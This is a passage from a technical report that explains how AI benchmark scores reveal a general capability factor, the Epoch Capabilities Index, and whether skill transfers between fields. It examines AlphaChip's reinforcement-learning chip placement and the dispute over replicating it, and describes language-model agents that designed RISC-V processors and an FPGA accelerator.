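Each test has an average of 50 and the same spread. (Real tests don't, so analysts usually rescale them first.) Subtracting 50 from model A's scores leaves −30, −30 and −10. The analysis then looks for the weights that make the weighted sum differ most from model to model, on condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here they are 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 for each of the other tests, so model A's first component is

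$$0.61 \times (-30) + 0.56 \times (-30) + 0.56 \times (-10) \approx -41$$

The squares of the twelve differences from the average add up to 6,000. The squares of the four first-component values add up to about 4,940, so one number per model captures 82 per cent of the variation. All three weights are positive, so a model with a high value tends to have high scores on all three measures. Analysts call such a component a *general factor*.

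The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In this table it is programming minus law, and it accounts for another 13 per cent of the total. Models B and C are high on it because their programming scores are high relative to their law scores.

The method comes from the study of human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general intelligence factor to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as Krakauer recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Early studies disagreed about whether language models have a similar factor. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, while Ilić and Gignac found a single one that explained about 66 per cent of the variation among 591 models. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this conflict as a sign that the tests didn't cover a wide enough range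 of abilities for the factors to mean much.

The calculation does not depend on how the models got their scores or on how high those scores are. If every law score in the table were halved, the components would be the same after rescaling, so there can be a strong general factor even when models are far worse in one field than in another.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA-Diamond, the graduate science test, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models. This method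 may have made the models' profiles look more alike than they are.

The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to visual tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

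Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models still did better at software engineering than their overall level predicted, but that their shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic may have put more work into mathematics, or its other training may have begun to help with it, and the scores can't show which.

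### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the idea of a general factor into a single score for each model. It is meant for comparing models that never took the same tests, which is common because benchmarks soon become too easy and researchers replace them. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

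$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores alone, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

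Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is steeper for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, than for WeirdML, a test of machine learning on unusual problems. So as a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML.

The index assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, concede that this isn't strictly true but defend it as a simplification that works. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their version explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model could still get a low ECI despite excelling in its own field.

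### Three explanations for one correlation

If training in one field improved a model in the others, this transfer would produce a general factor. Size could produce one without any transfer, because a larger model trained on more text learns more about every subject in that text. It can improve at both law and mathematics without either helping the other. Training separately in each field would also produce a general factor if the same companies could pay for all of it. A company that can afford to collect practice problems in mathematics can probably afford them in programming, science and office work, so its models would lead in all of these fields even if each one needed its own data.

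Epoch AI draws a similar contrast between a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance at everything, and a "contingent" one, in which developers have to do unrelated work for each ability. The explanations make different predictions in two situations:

| Explanation | Models of the same size and age | An unusual test that no developer trained for |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Scores still rise together | Models with a high general factor do well |
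| Size | Scores mostly stop rising together | Larger models do better if their pretraining covered the subject |
| Separate training | Scores still rise together, because some developers train on more fields | A high general factor gives little advantage |

A developer could test this more directly by training a model further in one field and checking whether its scores in the others change, as researchers have done with small models.

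Size clearly accounts for part of the correlation among open models. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and linked about 40 per cent of the variation in scores to model size. The best-fitting structure had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, and gains from size on one benchmark sometimes went with losses on another. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) also used leaderboard results and found that the dominant factor disappeared once his statistical model treated size separately.

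Different skills are linked to different aspects of scale, though. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mathematical skill was most strongly associated with the amount of training data and common-sense reasoning with model size, while instruction following was only weakly associated with either.

The sizes of the leading commercial models are mostly secret, so release date has to serve as a rough substitute. Krakauer found that one component explained 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five tests, and still explained 77 per cent after he removed the trend over time. This suggests that scores rise together only partly because newer models are better overall. He also found that, on four tests, the share explained by one component fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among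 those released since September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The second figure comes from four models, so the drop is only a hint that models have become more specialised.

Even a strong correlation between scores in two fields may only reflect the general factor. One way to check is to hold the ECI constant and see whether the correlation remains. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) did this when comparing its own test with several benchmarks. With the ECI held constant, the test's correlation with METR's time horizons, a measure of how long a task a model can complete, fell only from 0.83 to 0.74, but its correlation with the game-playing benchmark Balrog fell to 0.07. A correlation between software and circuit-design scores would need the same check before anyone took it as a sign of a special connection between the two.

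Telling transfer from separate training is harder. Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual test that models haven't practised for and checking whether it tracks general capability, but admits that outsiders can't tell which tests are unusual because they don't know what was in the training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) comes close to such a test. It gave five leading models 80 programming problems in mainstream languages and in esoteric ones, which hobbyists invent as puzzles and hardly anyone uses. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model scored above 11.2 per cent in any esoteric language. This is evidence against the idea that programming skill carries over easily even to other programming languages. But esoteric languages are awkward by design, so human programmers would probably struggle with them too.

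The general factor is therefore weak evidence for transfer, because model size and separate training could together produce most of it. The controlled experiments are better evidence of how far skills carry over, and they do show transfer between mathematics and programming.

### How uneven the models are

In 2025 METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared AI models' *50% time horizons* across fields. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines this horizon as the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, mathematics contests and software, but their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

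Horizons for computer use were roughly two years behind those for software but were growing about as fast. A strong general factor can therefore coexist with large gaps between fields. Progress was slower in self-driving, where horizons doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every 3 months for a mathematics contest. But Tesla's driving software is a different system from the language models, so this comparison is weak evidence about any one model.

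METR's figures are rough because it worked from published scores and some benchmarks had no measured human times. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed that difficulty rose with task length in the same way as in its own software tests. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75 per cent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so the short horizon there may reflect poor clicking more than poor planning.

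The levels have also changed since then. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) cites a 50 per cent success rate for Anthropic's Mythos on tasks of up to 16 hours. But METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Some forecasters expect AI systems to close such gaps once they can do AI research themselves.

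Some of the widest gaps involve tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 17 kinds of visual problem, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 per cent and got nothing right on 11 of the 17 kinds. Claude Fable 5, which ranks high on reasoning and coding leaderboards, scored 3.5 per cent.

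There were only five problems of each kind, and researchers have a reason to publish tests that models fail, so results like these don't show how common these gaps are. The ECI wouldn't reveal such gaps, because it measures a benchmark's difficulty by how other AI models do on it, which may be very different from how hard people find it.

Models also have gaps outside vision. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2026 figure that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, though these failures may come from a robot's hands or sensors as well as its software.

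*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) helps to locate one such weakness. The researchers gave models a memory game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already known to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.989 when the researchers added a text description, which contained no new information about the game. GPT-5 could evidently keep track of the boxes, but not reliably from the image alone.

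## Reinforcement learning applied to chip layout

AlphaChip, a system for laying out computer chips, is a simpler case than a commercial language model because Google researchers trained it only on chip layouts. It tests whether reinforcement learning, a technique known from board games, works on an engineering problem, and whether practice on some circuits helps with others. Google reported in 2021 that both were true, and other researchers have been checking those claims since.

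### From an architecture to a finished chip

A chip project starts with the *architecture*. Engineers decide what the chip will do, how many processing units and how much memory it needs, and how data will move between them. They then write the register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes this behaviour exactly but doesn't specify where anything goes on the chip. Language models that write or revise hardware code, including Google's AlphaEvolve, are used at this stage.

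*Synthesis* software turns the RTL into a *netlist*, a list of components and the connections between them. Most components are *standard cells*, which are tiny logic gates. The others are *macros*, much larger units such as memory arrays. A chip has dozens of blocks, and one block may contain a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells.

*Floorplanning* and *placement* give each component a position. Designers often place the macros first and let software fit the standard cells around them. Next, EDA tools build the network that carries the clock signal and draw the wires (*routing*). Engineers check that signals arrive on time, that the layout obeys the manufacturer's rules and that the circuit still does what the RTL describes. They then send the design for manufacture, a step called tape-out.

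Placement matters because signals between distant components take longer and use more power, and because the router may run out of room if too many wires cross the same area. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reports that a designer can wait up to 72 hours for EDA tools to evaluate one layout. The designer then moves some macros or asks the RTL engineers to change their code, and this cycle goes on for months. The paper, published in *Nature*, introduced the system that Google later named AlphaChip.

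### How AlphaChip places a block

Some of AlphaChip's creators had already worked on a different placement problem. In *Device Placement Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Pham and colleagues (2017) trained a model to decide which processor should run each part of a large neural network, with a reward based on how fast the network ran. The model's assignments beat experts' rules of thumb on an image classifier and two language tasks. Chip layout is similar in the abstract, since it also assigns connected parts to limited resources.

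AlphaChip treats layout as a one-player game. The board is an empty block divided into a grid, about 30 rows by 30 columns on average, and the pieces are the macros. AlphaChip places the macros one at a time, roughly from largest to smallest. For each macro, a neural network called the *policy* gives every grid cell a probability. The program rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area too crowded, then picks one of the remaining cells at random, weighted by probability.

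When all the macros are down, a simpler program places the standard cells, which it has grouped into a few thousand clusters. It treats the wires as springs that pull connected parts together. Only then does AlphaChip get a reward:

$$R = -W - \lambda C - \gamma D$$

Here $W$ is the estimated wire length, $C$ is congestion (how much of the space for wires is used in the busiest areas) and $D$ is density (how tightly the components are packed). The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much congestion and density count relative to wire length. Lower values of all three terms are better, so a better layout has a reward closer to zero. Training then makes the choices that led to better layouts more probable, and the game starts again.

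To estimate wire length, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each set of points that must be connected and adds the rectangle's width to its height. If the points are at (1, 2), (4, 3) and (2, 6), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. The program can do this for every connection in a fraction of a second. It has to be fast because the policy needs tens of thousands of scored layouts to learn from, and EDA tools would take far too long to score them properly. The reward is therefore only a *proxy* for what designers want, which is a chip with good PPA whose signals arrive on time.

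The policy also needs a description of the circuit that works for any netlist. AlphaChip produces this description with a *graph neural network*, which treats components as points and connections as lines between them. Each component starts with a list of numbers for its type, size, position and connections. The network uses the lists of each pair of connected components to compute a list for the line between them, then updates each component's list by averaging the lists of its lines. After several rounds of these updates, a component's numbers also reflect its neighbours and its neighbours' neighbours. The team first trained this network to predict the rewards of 10,000 finished layouts, then built it into the policy.

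AlphaChip trains on other blocks before it lays out a new one. The AlphaChip literature calls this pretraining, although it is much narrower than the pretraining of a language model. For the main results in *Nature*, the team trained the policy for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the company's own AI chips, and then continued training it on each new block for up to six hours.

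### Two claims about transfer

AlphaChip applies a method from game-playing AI to engineering, although it is often cited as an example of AI skill moving between the two. In the announcement *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024), Google DeepMind compares it to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, its systems for Go, chess and shogi, but AlphaChip never learned to play Go. Adapting the method took a good deal of new work, including a different network and a reward designed for chips. The *Nature* paper suggests that the approach could help with problems such as city planning and vaccine distribution, but doesn't test it on any of them.

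The other claim is that experience with some chip blocks makes AlphaChip better and faster at placing new ones. The team's preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), calls this transfer learning. The claimed transfer is one of skill, but it is narrow because all the blocks belong to the domain of chip layout.

The claims can fail separately. Practice could help AlphaChip a great deal and still leave it behind older software.

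### What Google has reported

The *Nature* paper compares AlphaChip's layouts for five TPU blocks with those Google's engineers had made for the previous generation of the chip. In every block, AlphaChip's slowest signal was less late than the engineers', but the total lateness over all signals was higher in three of the five. AlphaChip's layouts used less power in three blocks and less wire in three. In one block, AlphaChip cut the area by 16 per cent and the power by 12 per cent, while in the other four the areas differed by less than 1 per cent. These results fit the abstract, which calls the layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones. AlphaChip's bigger advantage was speed. After two days of initial training, it needed at most six hours for a block, while the engineers had taken months.

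AlphaChip also did better than RePlAce, a leading academic program. RePlAce finished in under an hour on one processor, but the AlphaChip team judged its layouts for three of the five blocks unusable.

The evidence that policies learned from earlier blocks came from comparing pretrained policies with ones trained from scratch. On a processor design called Ariane, a policy trained from scratch took 48 hours to approach the quality that a policy pretrained on other blocks reached in six. Results also improved as the number of pretraining blocks rose from two to five to 20. But the team measured these gains by the proxy and didn't show that they led to better finished chips.

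In September 2024 the team published an addendum in *Nature* with more detail about the method, and Google released a *checkpoint*, a copy of the policy already trained on 20 TPU blocks. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that 10 of AlphaChip's layouts were used in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and seven in Axion, a general-purpose Google processor. The chip company MediaTek has also announced that it adapted AlphaChip for its own designs.

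Google wouldn't knowingly put bad layouts in chips that its AI business depends on, so its use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the layouts are fit for manufacture. It doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the alternatives. As evidence that it does, Goldie and colleagues cite an internal study from May 2020 in which engineers ranked unlabelled layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 with three ties, and another by 15 to 1 with four ties. Software licences prevent Google from publishing the comparison, so outsiders can't check the result.

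It also isn't clear how much work people do on a layout after the system produces it. *A2Perf* (2025), a set of tests that includes Google's released code, says that designers use such systems to produce a first layout and then refine it by hand.

### The dispute

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, tried to replicate the work on public designs. They had to reconstruct parts of the method that Google hadn't released as readable code. In their tests, AlphaChip did worse than human designers, Cadence's commercial chip-design software, and *simulated annealing*. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, starts with any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the improvements and, early on, accepts some changes for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck on a layout that no single change would improve.

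In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined this replication with an unpublished internal Google study that had reached similar conclusions, and argued that the *Nature* paper hadn't advanced the field. He repeated the argument in a 2024 article, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. *That Chip Has Sailed* responded to these criticisms.

Everyone involved has a stake in the outcome. Goldie and Mirhoseini led the original work. Kahng helped to create RePlAce and, by his own public account, reviewed the *Nature* paper before publication. Markov has worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and Goldie and colleagues say he was also an author of the unpublished study. Markov alleged misconduct as well as error. Goldie and colleagues deny it and quote a *Nature* editor who concluded after an investigation that there was "little that actually needs correcting".

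Cheng and colleagues have since redone their experiments. The new version, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, passed peer review at a journal in December 2025. It uses Google's checkpoint and addresses each objection to the first version.

Goldie and colleagues' main complaint was that the first replication trained AlphaChip from scratch instead of pretraining it, which they likened to judging AlphaGo before it had seen a game of Go. The San Diego team replied that Google's instructions said training from scratch gave comparable or better results on Ariane, and that no pretrained policy was available then. Both points are fair, since the first replication couldn't show how good a pretrained AlphaChip was, and Google had made a better test impossible. The new version tests AlphaChip both from scratch and from the pretrained checkpoint.

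The first replication used less computing power than the *Nature* work, with 26 programs generating practice layouts instead of 512 and eight graphics processors instead of 16. The *Nature* team also said that it stopped training too early. Cheng and colleagues now run 256 of these programs and train for up to twice as long as Google's instructions suggest. They still use eight graphics processors, citing a 2022 paper by Google researchers that recommends that number and reports that running more of the programs only saves time. Their best evidence that they ran the system properly is a cost of 0.761 on the one 7-nanometre test design Google has released, which is lower than the 0.787 Google had published.

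The first tests used older 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, whereas TPUs use processes of 7 nanometres or less, where wire congestion differs. The new tests include Google's 7-nanometre design and three others in an academic 7-nanometre process. These designs are a big improvement, but they still aren't TPU blocks, which Google keeps secret.

Markov objected that the *Nature* paper hadn't disclosed that AlphaChip's software used component positions from a commercial tool to group the standard cells. The first replication had found that using these positions shortened the wires by up to 10 per cent. Goldie and colleagues replied that removing them made no difference on a TPU block, and the updated replication, which used newer code and a different process, also found no benefit. The paper should have disclosed this step, but the step doesn't seem to explain AlphaChip's results.

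Markov argued that a policy can't learn to improve timing from a reward that doesn't measure it. To test AlphaChip's reward, called the proxy cost, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design and compared their rankings by proxy cost with their rankings after routing. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total lateness. Goldie and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this test because it left out layouts with a high proxy cost. The new test also leaves them out, which probably weakens the correlation, since it is harder to rank layouts that are all fairly good. The proxy cost may therefore help rule out bad layouts but be nearly useless for comparing the timing of good ones.

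### What happened with the released checkpoint

The table gives the total length of wire after routing, in metres, for some of the updated replication's test designs. Shorter is better. The two AlphaChip columns show results from the same algorithm, with one policy trained from scratch and the other starting from Google's checkpoint.

| Design and process | AlphaChip from scratch | AlphaChip from checkpoint | Simulated annealing | Cadence program | Human designers |
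|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 7 nm | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 11.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 47.8 | 33.2 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 25.9 |
| MemPool Group, 45 nm | 119.6 | 112.5 | 115.2 | 102.9 | 107.6 |

Cheng and colleagues present their results as evidence against AlphaChip, but the first two columns support one of Google's claims. On BlackParrot, a four-core processor, training from the checkpoint produced shorter wiring than training from scratch, by 22 per cent in the 7-nanometre process and 31 per cent in the 45-nanometre one. On an enlarged version of Google's test design, with 532 macros, training from the checkpoint worked and training from scratch never did. The only relevant difference was the checkpoint's pretraining on TPU blocks, so skill learned on those blocks transferred to the new designs.

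Markov pointed out that AlphaChip might have been reusing old solutions if the practice blocks in the *Nature* work closely resembled the test blocks. Outsiders can't check this for TPU blocks. But practice on TPU blocks also helped with BlackParrot, which isn't a Google design, and this partly addresses his suspicion.

The transfer has limits. The 1 per cent gain on Ariane is smaller than the normal variation between runs, and most of the other comparisons use a single run of each kind. On Ariane, the checkpoint also didn't reach a good layout much sooner than a policy trained from scratch, which contradicts the eightfold speed-up that Google reported. The San Diego team had little success with Google's instructions for pretraining. When they trained policies on flipped and shifted copies of a design, the results were worse than with Google's checkpoint, and on their largest design the training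 failed when they included five or more variants.

The other columns count against the claim that AlphaChip outperforms existing methods. The Cadence program produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine tests. Human layouts were better overall than the checkpoint's in five of six cases on the larger designs.

Wire length isn't quite a fair way to compare AlphaChip with simulated annealing, because both were minimising the proxy cost. In these tests, congestion and density each had a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.01 in the *Nature* paper, and together they made up over 90 per cent of the cost of the checkpoint's layout for the 45-nanometre BlackParrot. But annealing also had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine tests. AlphaChip won the other three, all on MemPool Group, the largest design, so annealing's lead may not hold for every kind of block. The team reports that the checkpoint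 beat annealing on total lateness in six of the nine tests, although by their printed scores it seems to have won only four or five.

The three methods used very different amounts of computing time. If one graphics processor counts as ten ordinary processors, reinforcement learning from the checkpoint took about 21,500 processor-hours to place the 45-nanometre BlackParrot. Annealing took about 900, and the Cadence program took fewer than three.

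Google could reasonably object that Cheng and colleagues didn't test the AlphaChip it uses now. They set out to test the 2021 method, so they left out a newer program that Google recommends for placing standard cells. AlphaChip was trained on TPU blocks, so it may also do better on them than on public designs. Google could show whether it does by publishing results for a few older blocks. Google didn't provide any benchmark results when Communications of the ACM asked for them.

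Google's evidence so far shows that AlphaChip can produce layouts good enough for advanced chips, but in the San Diego tests, methods that need less computing power usually matched or beat it on public designs. These findings are compatible. Markov suggests that Google may use its own tool even where others are slightly better, at least for blocks that don't limit a chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, and say that the TPU team was slow to trust AlphaChip's layouts even after those layouts were beating human ones. It is hard to know who is right without the internal comparisons.

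### After AlphaChip

AlphaChip prompted many other attempts to place macros with reinforcement learning, some of which address its weaknesses. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that AlphaChip gets no reward until it has placed every macro, so it needs many attempts to learn which moves were good. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) instead trains a policy to adjust an existing layout, which gives it useful feedback after each change. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) describes a system that borrows more from game-playing AI, combining reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead technique that AlphaGo used.

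This work shows that the method has spread among researchers, but it doesn't yet show that the method is better than the alternatives. Cheng and colleagues note that most of the successors they reviewed report results only on old contest designs and don't measure power, performance and area (PPA) after routing.

Goldie and Mirhoseini have gone on to start a company. In 2025 they founded Ricursive Intelligence, which is developing AI to automate chip design.

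## Whether skill at software carries over to circuit design

AlphaChip is used after engineers have written a circuit's RTL. Language models can now write the RTL, so circuit design is a natural place to look for transfer from software. Between 2023 and 2026, the models went from answering engineers' questions to producing layouts of whole processors, but some of their mistakes suggest that they treated circuit design like programming.

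### What a programmer would misread

These lines of Verilog describe two registers, `a` and `b`, that each store a number. The first line makes both update whenever the clock signal rises, which happens billions of times a second in a fast chip.

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
  a <= b;
  b <= a;
end
```

Suppose `a` holds 1 and `b` holds 2. A programmer would read the lines in order: `a` becomes 2, then `b` takes the new value of `a`, so both end up as 2. In the circuit, the registers swap values, and `a` holds 2 while `b` holds 1. The lines describe wires from each register to the other, and both registers load whatever is on their wires at the same moment. (Verilog has another operator, `=`, that would make these lines take effect in order. Beginners often confuse the two.)

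A circuit also has to produce its answer in time. Between one clock tick and the next, signals must get through all the logic that separates one register from another. The slowest route is the *critical path*, and it limits how fast the clock can run. Here are two ways to add four numbers:

```verilog
// Version 1
sum <= a + b + c + d;

// Version 2
ab  <= a + b;
cd  <= c + d;
sum <= ab + cd;
```

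Version 2 can run on a faster clock, although to a programmer it looks like a longer way of doing the same thing. In version 1, signals have to get through at least two additions in a row before the next tick. Version 2 keeps the intermediate results in their own registers, so signals only have to get through one. If an addition took 0.3 nanoseconds and nothing else took any time, the clock could run at about 1.7 GHz in version 1 and 3.3 GHz in version 2. Version 2 needs two more registers, and its answer arrives one tick later. Engineers call this technique *pipelining*, and most processors depend on it.

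Models also have far less circuit code than software to learn from. *Revolution or Hype?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the public data on chip designs is many orders of magnitude smaller than the text used to train language models. Companies guard their most advanced designs, and even vendors of chip-design software that see many customers' circuits have to keep each customer's data separate.

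Mistakes also cost more in chip design than in software, because a chipmaker has to manufacture the chip again, while a software company can send out a fix. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) write in *Design Conductor* that a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, and that estimates often put verification at more than half of a project's total cost.

But much of an engineer's work on a chip is ordinary programming, such as writing tests and the scripts that run EDA tools. Engineers can also make the design work more like programming. For parts of its Jalapeño chip, OpenAI used XLS, an open-source tool that generates Verilog from code that is closer to conventional software. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), this suited the language models because they could do much of the work as code.

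### What extra training on chip data added

In *ChipNeMo* (2023), Nvidia researchers tested how much a general model gained from specialized training. They continued pretraining Meta's LLaMA2 on 24 billion tokens of chip-design documents and code, then fine-tuned it on about 57,000 examples, some of which were ordinary chat, according to *ChipAlign* (2024). They also adapted how the model split text into tokens and added a search system for technical documents.

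The team tested the model on three jobs: answering engineers' questions, writing scripts for EDA tools, and summarising and analysing bugs. With the extra pretraining, the model did better at these than the original LLaMA2 and was no worse at general tasks. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, beat GPT-4 at the first two jobs and was competitive with it at the third.

GPT-4 was one of the best general models of its time, so general ability evidently hadn't made up for a lack of training on chips. But none of the three jobs involves designing a circuit. An assistant for chip engineers also needs to know about particular tools and projects, and a model can't work out those facts from skill at software.

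Models have since become much better at writing RTL. Xu and colleagues report that by 2025 many already scored highly on the second version of VerilogEval, a test of writing Verilog. Researchers were replacing it with a newer benchmark, CVDP, because VerilogEval could no longer separate good models from better ones. Xi Wang, one of Xu's co-authors, considers existing benchmarks too simple for real hardware and wants tests that cover timing, PPA and advanced verification. Another co-author, Igor Markov, warns that training on similar data can raise models' benchmark scores without making them more useful.

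Training on Verilog probably accounts for a good part of the improvement, since skill in Python helped models so little with the esoteric languages in EsoLang-Bench.

### A processor from 219 words

A harder test is to design a whole processor and lay it out. Design Conductor, an agent system from the company Verkor, uses general language models to do this. Krishna and colleagues gave it a 219-word specification for a simple core that runs RISC-V, an open instruction set. The core had to have a five-stage pipeline and average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, with a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz. They also supplied manuals, free layout tools and Spike, a program that simulates how a RISC-V processor should behave.

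After 12 hours without human help, Design Conductor had produced several variations of a complete layout. The best could run at 1.48 GHz, a little short of the target. It scored about the same as a 2011 Intel Celeron on CoreMark, a standard test for small processors. The layout uses an academic 7-nanometre process, and its speed was calculated by design software rather than measured on a manufactured chip.

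The system first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it. It then wrote each module of the processor with its own tests, ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared the results with Spike's. When one register held the wrong number, it converted a recording of the circuit's signals into a table and searched it with a Python script. The cause was that the processor had jumped to another part of its program without discarding an instruction it had already fetched. A software engineer would find this way of working familiar, and it is the clearest sign in the project that programming skill was useful for hardware.

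Software habits also led to errors. Krishna and colleagues saw models reason about Verilog "as if it were sequential code". In one case, the system concluded that fewer interdependent lines of code would shorten the critical path. That mistake would lead someone to prefer version 1 of the addition example above to version 2. The system eventually corrected such errors by reading timing reports from the EDA tools, but it used extra time and tokens as a result.

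The team blames the large amount of software in the models' training, and expects the problem to disappear once AI developers take chip design more seriously. If that is right, the same training helped the models debug circuits but hurt their understanding of timing. The team didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't easily account for Krishna and colleagues' finding that the system still produced circuits that behaved correctly despite its sequential reasoning. A model that misread the swap example would produce a broken circuit. The models may apply Verilog's rules correctly but rely on programmers' intuitions about speed. Alternatively, the constant comparison with Spike may have caught the other errors early.

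The 219-word document also contained more expertise than its length suggests. Without the limit of 1.5 ticks per instruction, the system sometimes produced a significantly worse processor. It also made poor architectural choices that it detected only after layout, and in one case it responded to a timing problem by trying to add pipeline stages before looking for a simpler explanation. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects will still have to guide such systems.

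It is hard to say how much of the result came from general skill, because Verkor's system draws on its own knowledge base and the company keeps the details secret. Hsu (2026) has shown that such secret components may not be necessary. With a standard Claude subscription and no proprietary design tools, he went from a plain-language description to a 1.55 GHz layout. His four runs took just over two and a half hours and used $9.80 worth of tokens. His circuit may have been easier to design than Verkor's, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

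The models may also have seen similar processors in their pretraining data. Five-stage RISC-V cores are a common exercise, and the follow-up paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), acknowledges that the data may have included published ones. In that paper, a new version of the system spent about 80 hours designing an accelerator for TurboQuant, which compresses the data that a language model keeps in memory while it writes. A circuit for that task is much less likely to have been available to copy, so the result is better evidence that the system can design something new, although Verkor chose it as one of four examples from a larger number of trials.

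### An accelerator on a reprogrammable chip

Architect Labs, another start-up, went further and ran an AI-generated design on physical hardware. *Redwood* (2026) describes how, in under two weeks, the company's system designed an accelerator for running AI models. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the system produced everything below it, including the RTL, verification tests, formal proofs, firmware and kernels.

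A small version, Redwood Nano, runs a neural network of the type used in language models on an AMD Versal FPGA. An FPGA is a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture to behave as the circuit they want. Arizona State University's *The hardware revolution behind AI* (2026) explains that, unlike an ordinary processor, an FPGA doesn't fetch and carry out instructions one by one.

An FPGA is a good test of whether a design works, and a stricter one than a set of simulated tests. It can run far more of a real workload than a slow simulation can, with real drivers and memory, and the whole system has to work together.

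The FPGA prototype is a poor test of whether the design would make an efficient chip. Signals in an FPGA travel through configurable logic and switches, which take up space, use power and add delay. The same circuit built as a dedicated chip would have a different clock speed and power consumption, which engineers can only estimate before manufacture. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, Peddie therefore calls the project "a prototype and a projection". The working prototype supports the claim that AI can write functioning hardware, but Redwood's efficiency advantage is still an estimate.

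Efficiency is central to the company's pitch. R&D World reports that Architect Labs is offering Redwood for robots, drones and other devices with limited power, where it would compete with Nvidia's Jetson modules. Nvidia says its next small Jetson, due in the first half of 2027, will use 40 per cent less power than the current one at the same performance. Redwood's projected efficiency advantage over today's products could therefore shrink before anyone manufactures it.

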